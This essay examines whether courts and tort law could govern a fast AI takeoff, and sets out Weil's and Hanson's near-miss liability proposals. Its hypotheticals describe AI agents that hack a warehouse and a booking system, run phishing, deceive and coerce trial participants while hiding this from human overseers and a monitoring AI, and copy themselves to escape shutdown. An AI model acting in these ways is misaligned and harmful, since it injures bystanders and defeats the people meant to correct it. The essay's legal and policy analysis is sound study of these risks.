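# Whether courts and legal institutions could govern a fast AI takeoff, and the case that legal accountability comes first

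## What liability, takeoff and loss of control mean

AI liability is the legal responsibility that courts can place on a company or person when an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how far liability can govern the most capable systems. Some expect AI companies to face lawsuits, regulators and damages long before any AI escapes human control, and think this pressure can steer what the companies build. Others reply that a lawsuit can take years, while AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in months. Most of the law in dispute is American, because most of the leading developers and the main cases are in the United States.

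The law can act on a dangerous industry before any harm occurs, through rules and approvals (ex ante regulation), or afterwards, through tort law. Tort law lets victims sue whoever harmed them, for anything other than a breach of contract. A driver who hits a cyclist commits a tort, and so does a surgeon who botches an operation. Tort law needs no new statute to reach AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the general duty to take reasonable care already covers AI developers.

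### A lawsuit from complaint to appeal

In an invented case, a California developer called Northgate sells access to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A customer tells the agent to find the cheapest cold storage for a shipment of fish. The agent breaks into the network of Harrow, an Ohio warehouse firm, to read its prices, and in the process corrupts the software that runs the refrigeration. Compressors burn out, $4 million of Harrow's frozen stock spoils, and Harrow closes for two weeks. Neither the customer nor anyone at Northgate asked the agent to break in.

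Harrow's lawyers first file a complaint, which describes the harm, how Northgate caused it and what they want the court to do. Tort law is mostly state law, but a federal court can hear this claim because the companies are from different states and Harrow is seeking more than $75,000. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a defendant generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, Northgate can ask the judge to end the case early by filing a motion to dismiss. It might argue that the law would give Harrow no remedy even if every allegation were true.

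At this stage, the parties often dispute whether Northgate owed a duty of care to Harrow, a stranger with whom it had no contract. It fairly clearly did for the compressors and the spoiled food, because anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger other people's bodies or property owes them reasonable care. The restaurants that lost a week's trade because Harrow could not deliver have a weaker claim, because they lost only money. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If the agent had defrauded Harrow without damaging its machines, Harrow too might have had no negligence claim against the developer.

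If the judge lets the case continue, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. Harrow will ask for Northgate's test results, its engineers' warnings and the messages in which managers set the release date. Harrow's lawyers are looking for evidence of breach, which means that Northgate took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Courts give industry practice a lot of weight, so if Northgate skipped a safety test that its competitors routinely run, a court will usually treat the omission as strong evidence of carelessness.

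Most civil cases end before trial. A judge may grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the facts are not in real dispute and the law clearly favours one side, or the parties may settle, often on confidential terms. A settlement would compensate Harrow but leave no ruling for later courts to follow. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as one reason tort law develops slowly.

Suppose Harrow and Northgate do go to trial. Six to twelve jurors hear the evidence, and Harrow must persuade them that its account is more likely than not to be true. Besides breach, it must prove causation, meaning that something Northgate did or failed to do led to the agent's behaviour, which in turn burnt out the compressors. This can be hard, because Harrow must first discover that the intruder was an AI agent, and then whose agent it was. If another company had modified Northgate's model before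 selling it on, the two companies would probably blame each other.

Foreseeability is the least definite part of the test. A defendant is usually not liable for harm it could not have foreseen, and Northgate will argue that nobody could have predicted that a price search would end in wrecked refrigeration. Harrow will reply that Northgate did not have to foresee the damage to the compressors, because break-ins by agents pursuing harmless goals were a known danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings from experts and AI companies to count against developers when a criminal misuses a model, and the same reasoning seems to apply when an agent misbehaves without being told to. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and judges in different states could well reach opposite answers on the same facts.

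The loser can appeal. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, three judges read written arguments and often hear the lawyers for about 15 minutes a side. They decide whether the trial court made an error that matters, without hearing witnesses or taking new evidence. They may send the case back for further proceedings, which repeats part of the process. The U.S. Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year. On a pure question of state tort law, the state's highest court makes the final decision.

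### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Harrow's claim so far rests on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If Northgate tested the agent thoroughly and watched it closely but still failed to prevent the break-in, Harrow loses. Under strict liability Harrow would win, because the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care.

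Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity belongs on the list, a judge considers how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much society gains from it. Harrow could argue that only a handful of companies build such agents and that nobody yet knows how to make them reliably safe. Northgate would point to the millions of people who use its agent without incident. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify. But they note that courts rarely extend the list and typically refuse to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects they no longer control.

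Product liability is the law on harm from defective products. People often call it strict, but it mixes strict rules with rules much like negligence, and the mix varies by state. Harrow would argue that an agent that hacks strangers is defective on any view of what customers and bystanders may expect. But it would first have to show that the agent is a product. American courts have mostly treated software as a service unless it comes inside a physical object, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the point.

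Even a favourable answer would leave a gap, because product liability depends on commercial sale or distribution. Suppose that Northgate had never sold the agent, and that it broke out while doing research for Northgate's own staff. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Product liability would not cover the accident, but negligence would. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He would make it easier to use by letting a jury infer carelessness solely from the fact that a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Because this is only a proposal, a plaintiff like Harrow should still expect to pay experts to explain what Northgate did wrong.

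### What a court can order

If Harrow wins, it receives compensatory damages, which is money to cover the harm it suffered. Here that includes the cost of new compressors, the value of the stock and two weeks of lost income. If several companies share the blame, most states let Harrow collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares.

Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation, to punish or deter. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, explains that current law requires malice or recklessness before a jury may award them, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensatory damages. A jury could not award them for an honest mistake by Northgate's engineers, but it might be able to if a manager had acknowledged in an email that the agent hacked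 other companies during testing and then released it anyway.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Harrow might ask for one that keeps the agent off the market until Northgate has fixed it. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order without first notifying Northgate, normally for no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction requires notice and can last until the trial is over. If Harrow wins at trial, the judge can grant a permanent injunction.

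Harrow can sue only because it was itself injured. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the state's behalf, often under consumer-protection statutes, and seek injunctions and civil penalties paid to the state. Ohio's attorney general could therefore sue Northgate even if Harrow had settled.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to the online essay *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he thought a slow takeoff would be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

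Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, distinguished fast from slow takeoff differently. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he contrasted a sudden breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the wider economy, and argued that the continuous acceleration was more likely. His test for a slow takeoff, as quoted by the research project AI Impacts, is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, which is closer to the world economy's recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore still be the fastest economic growth in history. It counts as slow because a few years of extraordinary growth would give the world notice before the most extreme year.

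The same takeoff can be slow under one definition and fast under the other. Suppose AI transforms the economy for four years and then goes from human-level research to far beyond it in six months. Christiano would call this slow, but the other definition would make it fast. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term for this reason, and suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time on average than an abrupt one.

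Court cases take months or years, so for legal questions it is useful to call a takeoff fast if it lasts about a year or less. This is a much looser threshold than Bostrom's, which would make a ten-month takeoff moderate, but a takeoff of that length could begin and end while Harrow and Northgate were still arguing over documents.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The accident at Harrow's warehouse does not qualify if Northgate can cut off the agent's access and shut it down the same afternoon. Northgate would lose control if the agent copied itself to rented servers in several countries and the copies kept breaking into networks, with Northgate unable to find them all. A government or the owners of the servers might still be able to stop them, but in the worst case nobody could.

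The difference matters for every remedy described above. An injunction binds people and companies, so an order to shut down the agent achieves nothing if Northgate can't obey it. Damages can't make up for harms that Weil, in AXRP's interview, calls "practically non-compensable" because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment. Human extinction is the clearest example, but he also includes disruption so severe that the legal system stops working. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warned that the autonomy of AI systems might make after-the-fact regulation ineffective, especially where the risk is catastrophic.

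A fast takeoff would not necessarily end in loss of control, and a developer could lose control of an agent of ordinary ability without any takeoff. People worry about the two together because a rapid jump in ability leaves little time to find and fix a flaw. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the usual view that a slow takeoff gives developers a chance to adjust their safety methods before the systems become much more powerful.

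### The lag between law and technology

The complaint that law trails behind technology is much older than the argument over takeoff. Its classic form is Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can control a new technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling stress his practical advice to keep decisions reversible, for example by developing several technical options at once and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations.

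In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called the legal half of the difficulty "the pacing problem". Technologies change at an accelerating rate, while legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule and courts move slowly. Some activities therefore fall under rules written for an earlier version of the technology, and others under no rules. Shortly before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it, arguing that it might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. The court refused to issue an interim order, and its spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

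In most fields, society has survived the lag between a technology's spread and its regulation. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes a common pattern in which control eventually catches up. Americans, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. The article counts this as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Smog met that condition, though it damaged people's lungs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that rapid AI progress would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, which is how courts and regulators have usually learned. The dispute is over whether society could survive the same lag in a fast takeoff.

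## The view that legal accountability comes first

People who expect the law to cope with AI make one or more of three claims, but few make all three. The first is that lawsuits and regulators will address harms from AI before anyone loses control of an AI system. The second is that this early legal action will be enough to prevent a loss of control, because it will change what companies build. The third is that governments should put accountability for actual harm ahead of licences, bans and other advance rules.

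The forecast could come true even if the rest of the view is wrong. If Harrow sues Northgate next spring, a court will have dealt with a harmful AI agent long before any catastrophe, but Northgate could pay the $4 million, patch the agent and start work on a far more dangerous one. Someone could also recommend accountability first because they think every alternative is worse, while doubting that it will be enough. And even if lawsuits would be enough, a licensing scheme might prevent the same disasters with fewer victims along the way.

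The strongest argument for the whole view has four premises:

1. Small harms from AI are more frequent than large ones and come earlier.
2. General law, such as tort and consumer-protection law, covers these harms by default, so nobody has to pass a new statute first.
3. Companies that expect liability change their behaviour before any court rules.
4. Each case yields evidence and precedent that strengthen the next.

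The forecast depends only on small harms being frequent and on there being law that already applies to them. The conclusion that the law will prevent a loss of control also depends on companies responding strongly enough and precedent building quickly enough. Justifying the recommendation further requires comparing it with other policies.

### Small harms come first

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person. Like the break-in at Harrow, this began with a harmless request and hurt a stranger, though the loss here was minor.

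In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect small failures to come before large ones, because organisations do not trust a system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it any real power.

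This reasoning depends on a dangerous system failing its early tests. A system that behaved well while it was weak and badly once it had power would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect developers to catch it with better tests and by examining how their models work internally. Their account fits internal deployment less well, because a developer can give a new model important work before any customer has tried it.

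Small harms will almost certainly outnumber large ones, but how much warning they give of large ones depends on whether both have the same causes. A court that heard a hundred lawsuits over bad chatbot advice, for example, would learn very little about agents that copy themselves.

### General law applies without new statutes

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, has defended this premise at length. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she notes that people warned that the hot-air balloon, the car, the aeroplane and the internet would each make tort law collapse, but courts coped each time without reinventing it. She thinks the same is starting to happen with AI. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline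 honour the promise.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, but whether these laws suit general-purpose AI remains uncertain. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the firm that built the application and the user may share responsibility.

Lior thinks existing doctrine can handle both difficulties. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact alone. For victims who cannot tell whose system hurt them, she points to market-share liability. Courts developed it for DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women that injured some of their daughters years later. The daughters often could not identify the manufacturer, so each manufacturer paid according to its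 share of the market. The same rule might help Harrow if it never learned whose agent had broken in, but Lior acknowledges that courts have rarely extended it beyond DES.

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) tested the premise against 559 federal court opinions in disputes involving AI. Judges mostly applied existing doctrine, as Lior would predict, but that doctrine also limited which harms came before them. Only about 8 percent of the relevant opinions concerned negligent or intentional conduct that caused distress or some other identifiable harm. Intellectual property made up 29 percent, and the use of AI in legal proceedings another 27 percent. The sample probably understates the share of injury claims because it leaves out state courts, which hear much tort litigation. Still, the study supports a narrower premise, that general law applies by default to harms that fit a category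 lawyers already recognise.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) wants liability to be the "backbone" of AI governance, so he supports putting legal accountability first, but he does not think existing law is good enough to do this. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities with phishing emails. It covers its tracks well enough that a careful user would notice nothing. Under Rhode Island law as Weil describes it, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to. A bill he helped design would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a person would be a tort, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

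Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, would rather do without such bills. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that tort, contract and criminal law are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. In his view, legislatures that act out of alarm tend to write rules that protect the largest companies and then go out of date, because revising them is slow and legally risky for agencies. He would let judges develop the law case by case. This is a strong form of the recommendation. If hasty statutes do more harm than good, he has a reason to prefer judges even if neither judges nor legislators could stop a runaway system.

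### Companies respond before a verdict

The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, because its lawyers can estimate the likely bill and its managers can compare that with the cost of taking more care. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold AI companies accountable while Washington is deadlocked. He suggested that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general", meaning private lawyers who enforce the law when officials do not. Clarkson earns his living from such cases, but his claim is limited to what existing law can do now. He does not say that it would keep a far more capable system under control.

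The size of the threat depends on the standard of liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who see AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under existing law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, much as it has in computer security.

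Lior expects a different sequence. In her account, courts tend to treat a new technology strictly while they know little about its dangers, and relax towards negligence once its benefits and risks are clearer. She thinks this cycle suits AI because negligence is so hard to apply to it at present. A traditional test, the Learned Hand formula, treats a defendant as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity:

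B < P × L

If a $200,000 test would have removed a 10 percent chance of the $4 million loss at Harrow, Northgate should have run it, because the expected loss was $400,000. For advanced AI, nobody agrees on the right precautions, the probabilities or the size of the possible losses. If Calo is right about strict liability and Lior is right about negligence, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence in the years when it is hardest to prove.

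Weil points to a deeper limit in what courts examine. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built that kind of system at all. That decision may matter most for loss of control. A company could satisfy every court by following industry practice even if the whole industry was building something it did not know how to control.

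### One case prepares the next

A small lawsuit can have effects well beyond the sum at stake. Discovery may turn up test results that other plaintiffs can use, and an appeal may settle whether developers owe strangers a duty of care. Some evidence-gathering starts before anyone files a complaint. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Lior expects insurers to learn from past harms as well, and to use that experience to set premiums and advise their customers on prevention.

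This accumulation works better in some industries than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the injury to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much damage recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that wrecks a warehouse looks more like a faulty car, while the harm from a model that gives millions of people slightly worse advice would be much harder to take to court.

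### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can and should remain in control of it. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Electrification didn't clearly raise productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, and adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, one company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make people cautious, and regulators often make that caution a legal requirement.

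On this basis, the authors reject fast-takeoff scenarios. They accept that AI might greatly speed up the invention of AI methods, but they think its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which would remain slow. In their view, companies race to cut corners on safety when other people bear the consequences, and stop once regulation, including liability, makes the companies bear them instead. The authors cite steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation as examples.

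Narayanan and Kapoor's recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. They believe safety helped cause this difference. Cruise's case does show that the law can be used against a company long before any catastrophe. But a regulator could revoke the licence only because lawmakers had already required one, so the example supports advance rules at least as much as lawsuits.

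The two authors therefore accept the forecast and expect law to be one of several safeguards, but they do not put accountability first. They agree with an earlier analysis that liability "fares better" than ex ante approaches, because nobody can establish AI's risks before deployment, but they worry that causation is hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits could discourage useful technology. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and by protecting whistleblowers. Liability can deter companies only by imposing costs on them, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) counts it in resilience's favour that it "does not impose costs on AI companies".

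They do not oppose all new laws, however. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their argument does not cover laws on the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes.

### Hanson's preference for law over values

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what people should want from future robots. Most of his students wanted them weak and easy to kill, while experts at a workshop wanted them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that people forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without fear of theft or violence, rather than seek out feeble inhabitants or compare surveys of their values.

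Hanson argued that once robots become vastly more capable than people, humans will be like retirees in a foreign country. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live well on their savings if the robots respect property. He thought the robots more likely to respect human property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he placed his hopes in contracts for retirement and inheritance. If such contracts became common enough, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining the other contracts their own society depended on. He conceded that this might not work in every scenario.

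Clarkson and Lior want companies to be legally accountable for their products, whereas the law Hanson describes would bind the AIs themselves and would have to hold after people were no longer in charge. In 2009 he claimed that humans could live safely in such a world, not that the law would keep them in control. One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that sincerely wanted people to flourish would be far better than one that merely traded with them under a shared law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law makes violent conflict more likely, because under it the dominant strategy for both humans and AIs would be to permanently disempower the other. A blunter objection is that a superintelligence would not need human law.

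By 2023 Hanson's argument was closer to the lawyers'. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he predicted "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply competing AIs and face legal and customer pressure to make them behave. He wrote that AI makers already test their systems closely, because testing is cheap and they are liable for damage. He expected the worst failures to resemble managers stealing from a firm's owners, or military coups, and usually to leave the rest of the world unharmed. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company responsible, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance. He has also proposed a formula for the damages.

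Hanson comes closest of these writers to making all three claims, and he assumes that change will be mostly gradual. In a passage that Panickssery (2023) quoted in a forum post, Hanson gave a probability of "much less than one percent" that an AI would find a far faster way to improve itself and then escape its owners' control.

### Which premises need slow progress

General law applies no matter how fast AI advances, so a developer owes the same duty of care in the last week of a takeoff as in the first. Small harms do not depend on slow progress either, since AI agents are already causing them, but a fast takeoff would shorten the time between small harms and large ones. The forecast could therefore come true even if AI advanced very quickly.

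A precedent can help later plaintiffs only after a court rules in the first case, and a takeoff of less than a year would probably be over by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that slow adoption would leave time for the law even if research sped up. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators could be too late to intervene if adoption were very rapid. In their 2026 essay, they add that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same would be true of an AI agent that had copied itself onto rented servers.

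In a fast takeoff, the argument that legal accountability prevents harm would depend almost entirely on companies changing their behaviour before any verdict. That can happen quickly, because managers can cancel a release in an afternoon if their lawyers persuade them that the legal risk is serious. But the threat of a lawsuit works only if managers expect to still be around to pay damages. Those who think they are a year from building the most powerful technology in history may not worry much about a judgment four years away.

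## The view that companies should pay for near misses

The threat of a lawsuit gives a manager no reason to avoid causing human extinction, since no one could sue afterward. If an AI system killed a million people and the courts kept working, the developer would go bankrupt and most of the families would collect nothing. In an AXRP interview, Weil describes a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. That gamble is worth taking for the company but bad for everyone else.

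Weil and Hanson have each proposed that courts make companies pay for such risks early, after a near miss. A near miss is an incident with limited harm that shows how a much larger one could have happened. Its victims are alive to sue and the company still has money, so a court could make the company pay damages for the danger it created as well as the harm it did.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson made his proposal in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a takeoff in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes everyone's control. Hanson worries about this less than some people, but he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk is low and help a lot if it is high.

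Hanson argues that a fast AI takeoff would end in disaster only if many things went wrong at once. An AI system that someone has set to improve itself must find a secret and enormous improvement that works across a wide range of tasks and keeps producing gains. The system's values must change radically as it grows. Its owners must fail to notice, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or fight them off. He expects cases where only most of this happens to be far more common than cases where all of it does. An AI might try to conceal a plan and fail, or break free without being capable enough to threaten everyone. If companies paid more the closer they came to disaster, he reasons, their efforts to avoid near misses would also make the disaster less likely.

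Courts would apply strict liability, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough, and a company whose AI might do more harm than it could pay for would need insurance. The damages would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum above zero, and F, a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of the following conditions that helped cause the harm:

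- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and the AI does $10 million of harm. If none of the conditions contributed, the company owes $11 million. If four did, it owes $891 million, and if all eight did, it owes about $72 billion. The fixed sum M matters when an alarming incident happens to do little damage. With all eight conditions and only $1,000 of harm, the company would still owe more than $6.5 billion.

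With the same values, and counting only the $4 million of spoiled stock, Northgate would owe $45 million in Harrow's lawsuit if the court found that its software was an agent with a wide range of tasks. A finding of negligent monitoring would triple that to $135 million. If the court also decided that reading Harrow's private prices was stealing property, and that this helped cause the damage, the amount would triple again to $405 million.

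Weil objects to this all-or-nothing approach. Hanson told him that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil thinks they would still have plenty, because a court could face a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving". He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions equal weight. He would welcome a simple formula that tracked the real danger, which a legislature could write into a statute, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to design one yet.

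### Weil's clinical trial

Weil includes the size of the danger in the calculation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue.

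The system may have cared about nothing beyond finishing one trial. But the company probably couldn't have been sure beforehand that a system willing to deceive its overseers would stop there. Weil would therefore charge it for the worse outcomes it risked. He supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

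Compensatory damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Punitive damages: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for their injury. That is a strange windfall, and neither author insists that victims receive all of it. In the abstract of his original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil discusses legislation to divert part of the money into an AI safety fund. Hanson later added that much of the surplus under his proposal should go to a far more diffuse recipient than the victims.

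Punitive damages would apply only to uninsurable risks, meaning risks of harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary compensation would cover harm up to that amount, and only the risk of greater harm would count towards punitive damages.

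Even a tiny risk of extinction would lead to very large damages. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) considers a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction and sets the punitive damages at one millionth of the value of what would be lost. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so one millionth of the value of eight billion lives is about $80 billion, without counting future generations.

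Under existing law, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil explained to AXRP that in almost every state, a wrongful-death claim covers what the survivors lost but not the value of the dead person's life to that person, and such an extinction would leave no survivors, hospital bills or lost wages. He doubts that any court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach that result, but he would still like legislatures to fix the rule.

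Weil was still presenting the framework in a February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). It combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### When a dangerous system never reaches court

An award of $2 billion makes a company pay for the whole risk only if every deployment like the clinical trial ends in a judgment. Many would not, because some dangerous systems would happen to hurt nobody, some victims would never learn what had hurt them, and others would settle. If q is the share of deployments that do end in a judgment, the award has to be $2 billion divided by q to keep the company's expected payment at $2 billion. The values of q below are invented, to show how quickly the award grows as q falls.

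| Share of deployments that produce a judgment (q) | Punitive award needed | Multiple of the $10 million in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 200 |
| 50% | $4 billion | 400 |
| 10% | $20 billion | 2,000 |
| 1% | $200 billion | 20,000 |

Weil's own formula contains most of this correction. If U is the expected uninsurable harm, one plaintiff's punitive award S is:

S = U × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

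CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages. CT is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected its conduct to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

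If the two elasticities are equal in the clinical trial and such a deployment is certain to injure the 100 participants, CT is $10 million and each participant receives $20 million. If there is only an even chance that anyone will be hurt, CT falls to $5 million, each participant receives $40 million, and the total is $4 billion, as in the table.

Later in the same essay, however, Weil suggests an easier way to find CT. He writes that since the company will presumably withdraw a system that has misbehaved, the jury need only estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. That figure is $10 million no matter how unlikely the accident was, so the award would stay at $2 billion. At q = 1 percent, the company's expected punitive bill would be $20 million for a risk worth $2 billion. For the scheme to work as Weil intends, juries would have to use the expected harm, which is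 harder to estimate, and then increase the award further to make up for injured people who never sue.

A low q also brings back the problem that making companies pay for near misses was supposed to avoid, which is that a company has little reason to fear an award it could not pay. An award of $200 billion is twenty times the largest policies that Weil thinks insurers now sell.

### What American law allows now

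The clinical-trial company may have been only unlucky or a little careless, and punitive damages now require malice or recklessness. Weil's scheme also has no precedent, because courts have never based punitive damages on harm that didn't happen. As he explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), these damages typically make up for harm that a defendant did cause but that most victims won't sue over. Judges could declare advanced AI an abnormally dangerous activity without affecting other industries, but he sees no way for them to drop the malice requirement for AI alone.

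Weil replies that the requirement never suited the purpose of punitive damages well. He argues that courts need them whenever ordinary compensation would give a company too little reason to be careful, even if the company meant no harm. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued long ago that awards should rise as the chance of being caught falls. Courts did not adopt their proposal, and Weil told AXRP that nobody should expect courts to adopt his either. Legislatures could change the rule, but he acknowledges that their changes to tort law almost always make suing harder.

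The disagreement is partly about what punitive damages are for. If they are a way to charge companies for the risks they create, malice is irrelevant. Many lawyers think punitive damages also express society's disapproval, and on that view it is odd to punish a company that took every reasonable precaution. Weil's economic argument will not persuade a judge who holds that view.

Ramakrishnan thinks existing law reaches further than this suggests. In his view, a developer that defended a dangerous release by arguing that it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. A court could therefore punish some near misses without any reform. But the jury would base the award on how badly the company had behaved, and the amount might be unrelated to the size of the catastrophe it had risked.

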